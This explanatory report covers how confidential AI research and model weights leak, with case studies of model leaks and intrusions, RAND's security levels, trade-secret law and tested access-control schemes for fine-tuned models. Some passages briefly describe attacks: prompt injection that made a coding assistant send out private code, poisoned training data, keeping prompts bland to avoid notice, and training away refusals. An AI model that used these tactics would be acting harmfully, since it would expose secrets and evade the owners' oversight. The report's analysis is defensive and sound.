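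A similar leak at the French company Mistral involved a much smaller group. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly published model, in most of the tests users ran, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, because the company often released models without announcement.

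Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the leaker was an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had built the model to start work quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised (its weights were stored as shorter numbers to save space) and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that shows where a copy came from.

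Mensch did not say in his statement whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer, but it could have if each customer's copy had a different mark. Six bits are enough to tell 50 recipients apart. A leaker who knows about the mark may be able to damage it by altering the weights, so a watermark used in practice needs to be more robust than a bare six-bit mark. Identifying the customer did not help Mistral get the model back.

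Mistral had trained Miqu from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published, so anyone could compare the two models to look for what Mistral's training had added. Researchers later did this with the cake-baking models. The comparison would probably have recovered much less from Miqu, because it was a general model and quantisation would have blurred the differences. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, so a leak like this can expose research even if the training data contained none.

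### Unauthorised prompts to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of business partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The partners included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. Bloomberg then reported that a group of outsiders was also using the model.

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's report. The group got in by combining this member's access with a guess about the model's location online. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware adds that this information included the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models. These formats, which few companies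 would think to guard as research secrets, reportedly helped outsiders reach a closely restricted model.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group communicated through a private Discord channel and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted programme. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. That statement does not confirm the access, for which the evidence is Bloomberg's reporting.

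If Bloomberg's account is right, the group had used Mythos continuously since its release and still had access when the story appeared. It asked for simple things, such as websites, to keep Anthropic from noticing and cutting off its access. Anthropic could end the access once it knew which connection the group was using, but the prompts gave it little reason to look. Someone trying to extract confidential research from a model could avoid notice in the same way.

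The incentives also differ from those in the two leaks of weights. People who post weights still have working copies after the news spreads, but people with unauthorised prompt access have a reason to keep their group small and quiet, because they lose access as soon as the developer finds out. That secrecy limits the damage but may also delay discovery.

### Office software, a meeting room and an engineer

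On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the firm months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

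Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or weights. The company said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Cathedral carried out the test under a programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws, and says it accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and did not disclose all of its testing. Both have a commercial interest in how serious the finding looks, because Cathedral is a new security firm and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares. Both accept that outsiders got into internal systems but did not reach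 the weights, so it makes sense to rely mainly on that.

A laboratory might train a model on meeting transcripts and staff messages, then let only one compartment use the model. The originals would still be in ordinary office software from other firms. An intruder who could read them there would not need to extract their contents from the model. The originals would also be more trustworthy than the model's answers, which could be guesses.

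A case at OpenAI the month before involved even simpler technology. On 30 September, a security team sweeping a conference room found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind the television. According to the FBI, executives often discussed confidential technical and strategic matters there, including unpublished research. Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and that the company dismissed the engineer the same day.

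The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). Prosecutors had argued that the engineer was days away from leaving for Saudi Arabia. The defence answered that the family had bought its one-way tickets for a long parental leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. By mid-October, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence that any recording had leaked.

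The engineer was an employee but had no permission to use that room, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera when the device was planted. OpenAI added one, and around 5 October it allegedly filmed the engineer coming back to check behind the television. OpenAI had restricted the engineer's access by then, so Forlini sees the second visit as a continued breakdown in security. But the company was coordinating with the FBI and had just installed the camera, so it may have been waiting to see who came back.

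According to the FBI, the engineer had also used a "productivity tool" to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. Forlini presumes this was an internal OpenAI tool. If so, it was open to staff who had no reason to be in those meetings, much like the company model in the example of Bob and the pay policies. The answers could help someone find research secrets even if they contained none. Investigators later used the record of the questions as evidence, so logs can help establish who did something even when they fail to prevent it.

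In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with four counts of trade-secret theft. Fortune (2024) reported that Ding had allegedly taken AI technology from Google while secretly working with two companies based in China. According to the indictment, Google detected uploads by Ding in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who resigned later that month. Mugglehead reported that Google then learned a conference in Beijing had presented Ding as the chief executive of a company called Zhisuan, and that the FBI searched Ding's home in January. Dismissing an employee or closing an account can't recover anything the person has already copied or learned.

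### Size of the group

| Case | Who had permission | What outsiders obtained | How the owner found out | Could the owner cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Researchers approved case by case | Weights | Public link | No |
| Miqu | A few selected customers | Weights | Public post | No |
| Mythos Preview (reported) | Selected companies | Prompt access | Apparently from a report by others | Yes, after identifying the connection |
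| Cathedral | Anthropic staff | Salary data, transcripts, messages | Monitoring, then Cathedral's own report | Yes, but not to what it had already read |
| OpenAI device (alleged) | People allowed in the room | Nothing known | Security sweep | Yes, by removing the device |
| Ding (alleged) | Google engineers | AI trade secrets | Detected uploads | Not to anything already copied |

Miqu leaked even though only a few customers had it, and Mythos reportedly leaked on its first day. If leaks depended only on the headcount formula, these smaller groups should have been much safer.

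One reason restricted groups leak is that a short list of organisations can include a very large number of people. Apple and Goldman Sachs each employ tens of thousands. Presumably only a few of them had access to Mythos, but the reported intruders came through a contractor that was not among the intended users. Cathedral got in through software that other firms supply. When a company counts who can reach a secret, it should include the people who run its vendors' systems, even if they aren't on any list.

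Motive probably matters as much as the number of people with access. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu gave the models away publicly, which suggests they wanted to share them or get attention, not sell them. Such people may see little harm in leaking, so vetting designed to prevent misuse would not reliably exclude an over-enthusiastic customer.

The LLaMA leak also suggests that the rates Grimes estimated from government scandals are far too low for a popular set of weights. If Meta had admitted 1,000 researchers by the time of the leak (an invented figure) and there was an even chance of a leak within a week, each researcher had a 0.07% chance of leaking in that week. That is about 3.5% in a year, over 100 times Grimes's highest rate. With 10,000 researchers, it would still be about 15 times as high. A single case chosen because it leaked can't give a reliable rate, but it is a reason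 not to assume that researchers with a file thousands of strangers want will leak as rarely as civil servants with a secret that could end their careers.

Keeping a group small can still reduce the risk of leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how feasible different ways of obtaining algorithmic insights were. The experts rated weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of capability, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. All else equal, a group with fewer people has fewer such weaknesses. But all else is rarely equal, because developers tend to restrict the models and secrets that outsiders want most. Comparing leaks from restricted groups with leaks from larger ones would therefore make restriction look worse than it is.

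### Tracing the source

The advantage of a small group is clearer after a leak, when there are fewer people to investigate. Mistral identified the source within days as an employee of an early-access customer, while Meta, which had more recipients, has apparently not publicly identified its source. OpenAI says it used its own models to identify the recording device and the employee who had planted it. It had a limited number of people to consider, along with corridor camera footage and a record of the questions put to the productivity tool.

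Leaks through a public service are usually much harder to trace. The operators of the distillation campaigns used fraudulent accounts, for example, so a name in the log might not identify anyone. Vetted users have given real names, and their employers can question them. That may deter some people from leaking, though the Mythos reports suggest that this advantage disappears if outsiders use a contractor's connection. The log may then show only which vendor the prompts came from.

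How easily a leak can be traced also depends on the form of the secret. A copied model can carry a watermark, and a copied file may leave a record of who opened it. A one-sentence finding is harder to trace because former colleagues can share it in conversation. If it later turns up at a rival company, the rival can plausibly say that its own researchers discovered it. Fifty people may have known the finding, and its content doesn't show which of them shared it.

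### Missing cases

Leaks come to public attention when someone posts the material, reports a flaw, talks to a journalist or faces prosecution. If an approved researcher had passed LLaMA to one friend who kept it private, Meta might never have known. A company might also never learn that a former engineer had remembered a training method and taken it to a new employer without copying any files. The public record omits these undetected leaks, which makes leaking look rarer than it is, but it also omits the restricted groups that kept their secrets, which makes leaking look more common. Both gaps are probably large, so the published cases can't show what share of restricted groups leak.

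These six cases provide even less evidence about leaks through a model's answers. No one reportedly learned confidential research by questioning a model that had trained on it. The closest parallel is the document about Claude's character that Weiss recovered, but it was not a research finding and it came out through a public service.

The lack of such a case among these reports could mean that the danger is small, that attackers have had easier options, such as office software and people, or that such a leak would go unnoticed. Suppose a company lets all its staff use a model trained on every project's reports, and an engineer learns from it why another team's method fails. A year later, the engineer moves to a competitor and avoids the method. No file has gone missing, and the only trace is an ordinary work question in an old log.

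## Expert judgement and official guidance on training with secrets

No one can tell from the published leaks how often a model gives away its owner's research, so people who write rules for such models rely mostly on judgement. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the fullest set of rules in July 2026, in a report on algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They advise companies to keep a model trained on secret documents inside the security boundary that protects those documents.

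### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether attackers of a given strength could use each route to a secret and whether defences could stop them. The researchers converted the pooled answers into five-point scores and used the gaps between the attack and defence scores to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

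The resulting list has 44 routes of attack, 38 of which come from RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights. The six new ones mostly reflect how small a secret can be. An attacker can draw it out of a researcher in conversation, get it from a former employee, read it over someone's shoulder, or watch and listen from inside or outside the building. In the sixth, which is more unusual, an attacker tampers with training data so that the finished model later reveals secrets.

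Each security level should stop attackers of matching strength.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Test models kept off the public internet |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; limits on training with secrets |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices |
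| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with help from a state | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, travel rules, no external cloud coding assistants |
| 5 | 1,000 leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would probably take to protect a given secret from a given attacker, but they don't recommend a level, and they leave companies to decide which secrets justify the effort. They suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Training on confidential research complicates that choice because the weights then contain some of the insights, so the model needs the stricter of the two levels.

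### The same-boundary rule

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place the rule about training at level 2, among measures they regard as good practice for almost any company with valuable AI research. Highly sensitive insights should not go indiscriminately into the training or fine-tuning data of models whose outputs reach outsiders. A company that trains a model on documents containing insights should review the risk first and deploy the model only within the same security boundary. It should also limit the project so that the model's outputs add little to the risk of a leak beyond that boundary.

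A strict reading rules out open weights and a public hosted service. It also rules out giving vetted customers access, unless the company would let them read the documents themselves. A model for all staff is ruled out if some employees aren't allowed to see everything in its training data. Of the five release settings, only the single compartment is clearly allowed.

However, the wording can also be read more loosely. The ban on "indiscriminate" use suggests that a company could still train a public model on carefully chosen design notes, but the sentence about the boundary seems to forbid it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't resolve this or give the reviewer a test to apply, such as questioning two models, one trained with the documents and one without.

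A company at level 2 may not know exactly where its boundaries are, since managers decide informally who needs to know what. Level 3 introduces code names and lists of authorised people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company in which one team has a recipe that makes training much cheaper. Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, but she is not allowed to open it. Someone cleared for the recipe writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques. The monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert, because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before.

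A model trained on both teams' files could answer Chen immediately, without anyone deciding what to leave out. To follow the rule, the company would need a separate model for each compartment, or one trained only on documents that all its users may read. Either choice makes training on research records less useful, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams.

Lawyers recommend much the same rule. In *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data*, Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles (2026) imagine an intern who tells a company's new AI assistant that a question comes from a board member, and receives a list of takeover targets from old board minutes. They advise companies to match each employee's access to a model with their access to its training data, an idea that Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft have developed into a technical access rule.

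### Coding assistants

A company can train a coding assistant on its entire codebase, or let the assistant search the codebase for each request. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant has broader permissions than any individual user. Its suggestions can therefore show programmers parts of projects they aren't allowed to open, either by accident or because someone went looking for them.

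Neither of their examples quite demonstrates this danger for a trained model. In 2025, researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub Copilot Chat send out source code and passwords from private repositories. The assistant could read those files when it answered, so the leak didn't depend on anything in its weights. In the other example, researchers planted files in the training data of code-completion models to make them suggest weak encryption, which endangers the user's program but reveals no secret. The experiment with unpublished chip designs is better evidence, although the effect was modest.

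From level 4 upwards, developers who work with sensitive insights may not use cloud coding assistants that communicate with an outside vendor. This keeps them from sending secrets to another company in their requests, but it doesn't restrict what their own company's assistant has learned. A company could comply with the ban and still break the same-boundary rule by running a local assistant trained on every project's code.

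The habit behind the ban is common. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door When Data Is Fed to AI* (2026) cites a survey in which roughly four in ten employees report entering sensitive workplace information into AI tools without permission. Under Level 2, staff are already told not to send sensitive insights through insecure or unmanaged channels. That would cover a personal chatbot account, but perhaps not an assistant the company licenses from a vendor.

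### How far to trust the experts

The workshop participants worried more about people than about models, and consistently gave the highest priority to what spies call human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail, seduction, planted job applicants and friendly conversation. They were particularly concerned about employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a dinner. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, former employees may not recognise which parts of their knowledge are secret. Some technical routes, such as exposed passwords and tampered open-source software, also seemed feasible for attackers of every strength.

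If the experts are right, a company that restricts a model to 50 people but ignores what they say at conferences has addressed only the smaller part of its leakage risk. The larger part is what employees say, and restricting the model reduces that too, because employees without access can't let slip findings they would have learned from it.

The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, and on the value of compartments and personnel checks. They disagreed about the expensive measures. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against hostile states. Supporters of strict security and those who stressed the lost productivity generally agreed that the security was needed and that the loss would be large, but they disagreed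 about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify it.

The sample of twenty people is small and leans heavily towards security. One participant is listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, compared with three specialists in attacks through people. No one is listed as an expert in memorisation or extraction. A different group might have ranked leakage through models higher, or dismissed it more confidently.

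The ratings are also opinions about feasibility. A "yes" means an attacker could use a route, but the ratings don't measure how often anyone does or how much they learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments, so readers can't check how far human routes outscored technical ones.

The measures within each level are not ranked by priority. The researchers chose not to rank them because companies start from different positions, but this gives a company with a limited budget too little guidance on what to do first. It might start by encrypting its laptops and restricting browser extensions, postpone the rule about training data, and never learn which of these mattered most.

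The report is also less helpful on release settings than its predecessor, in which RAND analysed internal use and public services as separate environments for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues dropped that division for insights because insights turn up in so many places. Apart from the same-boundary rule, they offer companies little advice on public models beyond keeping sensitive details out of outputs and error messages. They also don't estimate how much safer restricted use is.

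### Released models in official statistics

Statistical agencies have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they have to publish results from confidential records without exposing the people and firms in them. Krueger, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, in *Statistical disclosure controls for machine learning models* (2021), separate the risk of giving researchers access to such records from the risk of releasing models trained on them, and consider the problem of access solved.

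The solution is a trusted research environment, a secure system in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data and staff check every result before it leaves. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (2023) that researchers can work with the data almost without restriction inside the environment, and that the limits apply when a model is about to leave. The arrangement resembles RAND's same-boundary rule, though it grew out of efforts to protect individuals such as patients.

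Checking a model before export is difficult. Staff can read a short table and notice an entry that identifies somebody, but they can't read millions of weights. Some types of model store a few of the original training records by design, and researchers may not realise that exporting the model would take this data out. A dishonest researcher could also hide whole images in a model. However, a project usually exports few models, which leaves staff time to review them in detail.

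Ritchie and colleagues found few guidelines in 2023 and no agreement even on what counts as disclosure. Computer scientists tended to ask how likely an attack was to succeed, while statisticians wanted to stop anyone from thinking they had identified a person, because even a mistaken identification could damage public trust. Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues have since proposed a framework in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* that starts when researchers design a project, long before they ask to export anything. It covers health records and other personal data, so it would need adapting for trade secrets.

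A case closer to business secrets comes from the US Federal Maritime Commission, which collects confidential contracts between shippers and carriers. Its staff trained a model to sort the contract terms into standard categories. Galantucci explains in *Securing Confidentiality in Machine Learning Models* that the data covered only a few carriers, so predicted freight rates could reveal what particular companies were doing. The commission has explored adding noise to the predictions and leaving out unusual routes.

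Galantucci gives agencies different advice for internal and public models. For internal models, they should make sure the training data reflect the wider population and test the outputs regularly. For public models, they should train on common and less sensitive information, or let outsiders submit data for processing without giving them the model, which amounts to preferring a hosted service to open weights. Galantucci recommends differential privacy for both.

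The preference for common information doesn't work for research. It suits official statistics, where a fact that is true of thousands of people is usually harmless and a rare combination of facts identifies someone. But a laboratory's most valuable secret may be a finding repeated in fifty reports, and a filter that removes rare records would leave it in.

### Trade-secret law

When a secret leaks through a model, the owner may still be able to sue, and the release setting affects the chances. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) sets two conditions for a trade secret under federal law. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016, the second condition referred to "the public" instead. Now,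 a method that every rival laboratory knows is probably not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, while proper means include reverse engineering and independent discovery. The definitions don't mention AI models, but they cover information however it is stored, which seems broad enough to include weights.

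A secret's owner is in the weakest position when the model's weights are open. Someone who lawfully downloads the weights and finds the secret in them can argue that they found it by reverse engineering. The owner would also have to explain how publishing a model trained on the secret is consistent with taking reasonable measures to protect it. As extraction tools improve, it becomes easier to argue that a secret in public weights is readily ascertainable.

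On a public hosted service, a rival who opens accounts under false names may be guilty of misrepresentation, but an ordinary customer who asks a plain question probably isn't. A trusted operator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is easier to sue, because passing the secret on breaches a duty. Suppose a company's model includes another team's method in an answer to an engineer who didn't ask for it, and the engineer realises that it is a trade secret revealed by mistake. If the engineer then discloses or uses the method without permission, that can count as misappropriation, even though the engineer received it by accident.

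Norris and colleagues warn that companies may lose trade-secret rights by putting confidential information into AI systems without nondisclosure agreements. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, explains that facts an employee has memorised at work can be trade secrets if they meet the definition, so a departing employee cannot use memorisation as a defence.

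The Bloomberg Government article, whose two authors work for the law firm Venable, goes further and argues that secrecy is lost as soon as information enters a system that retains and reuses data. It cites Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, in which the court treated the possible absorption of Waymo's designs into Uber's engineering as irreparable harm. It also cites a Federal Trade Commission case that forced Everalbum to delete models trained on improperly obtained biometric data. Both cases concern a company that used somebody else's information, and neither suggests that a laboratory loses its rights by training a model on its own records and keeping the model in-house.

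### How long a secret keeps its value

This protection costs money and slows research, so it matters how soon a secret becomes worthless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish how soon a better technique will replace the secret one from how soon somebody else will discover the secret independently. They write that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

The information advantage of working inside an AI company may be short-lived. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the research group Redwood Research, Buck's median guess is that the information from a job at a leading AI company is as useful as knowing now what a well-connected outsider will know in 2.5 months. Company staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers, though nobody has done a proper survey.

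Buck ranks algorithms and model designs as the least important part of this advantage, behind knowledge of safety work and of unreleased models. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, despite having less computing power and worse data, which suggests to Buck that companies have few lasting technical secrets.

However, the estimate concerns information that helps make AI safe, and a commercial rival would value other things. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that got all such improvements 2.5 months sooner would need about a fifth less computing power for the same result. That would save roughly $20 million on a $100 million training run.

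Some secrets also last much longer than average. By Buck's account, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, four times the median guess. o1 was its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

The 2.5-month lead is short partly because secrets leak. Buck's outsider hears industry rumours and talks all the time to company researchers, some of whom occasionally reveal what seem to be important secrets. A rival without those contacts would be further behind. Buck also notes that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on closed models' answers, so their methods are further behind than their results suggest. The short lead therefore doesn't prove that protection is pointless, since it might be longer if companies leaked less.

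Buck expects the advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition pushes companies to release models quickly, and then perhaps to grow a great deal if AI speeds up research and the leading company keeps its best models to itself. Faster research would also mean more progress in each month of lead. If METR's finding of doubled progress at Anthropic held for research in general, work that used to take five months would now take 2.5.

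Because confidential research can lose its value quickly, a company could train its public models only on research that is no longer valuable and keep newer work for models in restricted use. To do so, it would have to judge what its rivals already know, which is easy to get wrong. Buck has heard that when OpenAI was keeping quiet about training models to reason step by step, it wrongly assumed that other companies also knew about the method.

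## Tested ways to limit who can draw on which training data

A company that wants to follow RAND's same-boundary rule needs a way to decide who may use each model. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft offer one for fine-tuned models. The company starts with a base model trained only on public data and fine-tunes it on a set of internal documents. A user may use the fine-tuned model only if they have permission to read every document in that set.

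The argument for the rule is that everything in the fine-tuned model comes from the public base and the documents, so someone who may read all the documents could have built the same model with enough time and computing power. The company therefore doesn't need to estimate how much the model has memorised, and paraphrases are as harmless as exact copies.

### Choosing the users and the documents

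If a company fine-tunes a single model on all its files, there may be nobody with permission to read every file, and then nobody may use the model. Bhatt and colleagues therefore look for a good combination of users and documents. They draw a point for each user and each document, and a line from each user to every document that user may read. A biclique is a set of users and documents in which every user may read every document. The company can train a model on the documents in any biclique and give it to the users in that biclique.

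In this example, a company has three users, A, B and C, and four documents, D1 to D4. All three users may read D1. Only A and C may read D2 and D3, and only C may read D4. A biclique is a group of users and documents in which every user may read every document. The table shows the bicliques to which the company can't add another user or document.

| Users who get the model | Training documents | Permissions covered (users × documents) |
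|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | D1 | 3 |
| A and C | D1, D2 and D3 | 6 |
| C | D1, D2, D3 and D4 | 4 |

The largest biclique, a group of users who may all read the same set of documents, covers six permissions. The company would have to drop documents D2 and D3 to admit user B, or exclude user A to add document D4. A model for all staff could learn only from documents that all staff may read, and Bhatt and colleagues accept that this may exclude much of the useful material. A separate model for each user would cost far too much.

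If an administrator names the users in advance, a program can choose the training files in one pass by keeping those that all the named users may read. If nobody names the users, the task is to find the largest biclique, meaning the largest combination of users and files in which every user may read every file. This problem is NP-complete, and exact methods become very slow for large collections.

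Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut in which a program takes each distinct list of permitted readers, finds every document that everyone on the list may read, and adds anyone else who may read all those documents. It discards results with too few users or documents and picks the one that covers the most permissions. In the example, the three lists produce the three rows of the table. Microsoft offers a first version of this in its fine-tuning service, Copilot Tuning.

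The shortcut can miss the best answer. For example, if A and B may both read three documents, and each document also has one other reader (X, Y or Z), then grouping A and B with all three documents would cover six permissions. But the program starts from the lists A-B-X, A-B-Y and A-B-Z, each of which yields only one document and three permissions. According to Bhatt and colleagues, the shortcut works best when a few lists cover many files, as in many large companies. It suits a laboratory less well if researchers share reports one at a time with whoever asks.

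Covering the most permissions doesn't always produce the most useful model. If 5,000 employees may each read 200 canteen notices, the notices account for a million permissions, while 3,000 experiment reports open to a team of 20 account for only 60,000. The program will choose the canteen notices unless the administrator sets a high enough minimum number of documents. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that later versions could give important documents more weight.

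### Limits of the guarantee

The rule stops the model from widening anyone's access, so the number of people who can leak stays the same. But a cleared user can still pass secrets on, and the model may make that easier by giving them more to leak. An engineer with permission to read 3,000 reports has probably read a few dozen, but could ask the model for the most useful findings in all of them before leaving for a rival.

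The guarantee also depends on accurate permission lists. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Microsoft Copilot customers had found it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. An assistant that checks permissions correctly will still expose such material if the lists give people more access than they should have.

Access lists also change. If A loses permission to read D3, the company has to take the model away from A or train a new one without D3. The argument also fails if the company has trained the base model on internal files, such as a large archive of staff chat, because the users may not have permission to read those files.

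### Separate parts for separate permissions

In the example with four documents, the best single model leaves B with nothing and C without D4. Several designs are meant to serve everyone from one system by storing what the model learns from each set of documents in a separate part of the network.

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) divide a company's documents into security domains, grouping together documents that require the same permission. They freeze the original model and train a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) on each domain. When a user sends a prompt, a login system outside the model looks up which domains that user may see and activates only the matching adapters. The other adapters take no part in the answer, so no prompt can draw on them.

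The researchers, most of them at Oracle, tested this on two models, with seven and eight billion weights, and five collections of text. The separation worked when one domain was active at a time. Activating the wrong adapter lowered the share of exactly correct answers by up to about 50 percentage points on a set of short factual questions in ten domains. Simply telling the model to respect permissions did not work.

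Users with access to several domains are harder to serve. The method that needs the fewest resources activates all the domains' adapters at once and averages their effects, but the adapters interfere with each other, and performance collapsed beyond two domains. Merging the adapters in advance also lost accuracy as domains were added, but somewhat less. Training a new adapter on the combined documents of all the domains a user may see worked best. In the test with short questions and two domains per user, Llama 3.1 8B was 59 points more accurate with the right combined adapter than with a wrong one. The gap was 20 points with averaging and 18 with merging.

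Combined adapters take more training. Ten domains allow 1,023 combinations, although a real company would use far fewer. The small example needs only three adapters: one trained on D1 for B, one on D1 to D3 for A, and one on all four documents for C. Together they cover all eight permissions, but the company has to train on D1 three times. Each adapter follows Microsoft's rule, because everyone who can activate it may read all its training documents. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't support deep hierarchies of overlapping permissions and is hard to extend beyond a handful of domains.

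*AC-LoRA* describes a similar system, which also takes into account how closely a question resembles each adapter's training documents.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger separable parts. Its model is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token through a few of several sub-networks, called experts. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. With FlexOlmo, each data owner takes a frozen public model with seven billion weights and trains one new expert alongside it on private documents. Because each new expert is trained to work with the same public model, the experts can later be combined without anyone pooling the documents. Whoever runs the combined model can leave out a dataset by removing its expert.

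Shi and colleagues combined the public model with seven such experts, using public data such as news, code and mathematics as stand-ins for private collections. The average test score rose from 42.4 to 52.4, an increase of 24%, although they report an average relative gain of 41%. About half the rise came from mathematics and coding, where the public model had been very weak. Removing the news expert made the combined model worse at writing news but hardly affected its other abilities.

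A smaller version with four experts, which kept the datasets apart, had an average score of 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts trained on all the same data together scored 3.7 points higher, at 51.5, but needed about twice the computing power. With equal computing power, the conventional model could train on only half the data and scored 46.3, which was 1.5 points lower than the version that kept the datasets apart.

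Someone with access to an expert can still extract some of its training text. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and let it try ten times to continue each one. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. This happened for 0.7% of the documents with the mathematics expert included, and for 0.1% with a public model not trained on them. For sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

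Anyone who holds an expert's weights can use it, so the developer must keep any expert trained on confidential data out of an open-weight release. Within one system, the developer could publish the public part, offer one expert to vetted customers and keep another inside a single compartment.

An optional training step slightly weakens the separation. A program picks public documents that resemble each private collection, and the developer uses them to tune the router for all the experts. If the developer later removes an expert, the router settings for the remaining experts may still faintly reflect what the removed expert's data looked like. An organisation that wants a strict guarantee can skip this step with little loss in performance, since the average score fell only from 52.4 to 51.3 without it.

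### A secret key

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves protected information in weights that all users share, and trains the model to withhold it from users without a key. Authorised users put the key, made of ten random tokens, at the start of the model's instructions. Training makes the model more likely to answer a protected question fully when the key is present, and to refuse when it is missing.

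The researchers tested this on medical questions and on facts about invented authors, which they had first taught to the models. They protected the facts about a tenth of the authors. The method made the models only slightly less useful. With the key, Llama 3 8B scored 0.976 on questions about the protected authors, compared with 0.983 after ordinary fine-tuning, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 62.7 to 61.5.

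The access control was less reliable than it appears from the headline figures. Llama 3 8B responded correctly to 94.75% of the author prompts, but a model with no access control would have scored 90.91%, because only 400 of about 4,400 prompts should have been refused. Readers can calculate how many of those 400 the models answered anyway from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Correct responses | Protected author questions answered without the key |
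|---|---|---|
| No access control | 90.91% | 400 of 400 |
| SudoLM, Llama 2 7B | 96.09% | about 69 of 400 |
| SudoLM, Llama 2 13B | 98.13% | about 5 of 400 |
| SudoLM, Llama 3 8B | 94.75% | about 43 of 400 |

On the medical questions, the same calculation gives failure rates below 1%. Liu and colleagues report that the models refused every protected question when someone tried a wrong key. That result is hard to reconcile with the counts for the author questions.

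The robustness test covered only guessed keys. An attacker is unlikely to guess the key, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 possible keys, and would more probably rephrase the question or get the key from a colleague. The system has a single fixed key, so one careless user can expose the secrets to everyone. It also has only two permission levels. Anyone who gets the weights could probably train the refusals away, as other researchers did with the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B.

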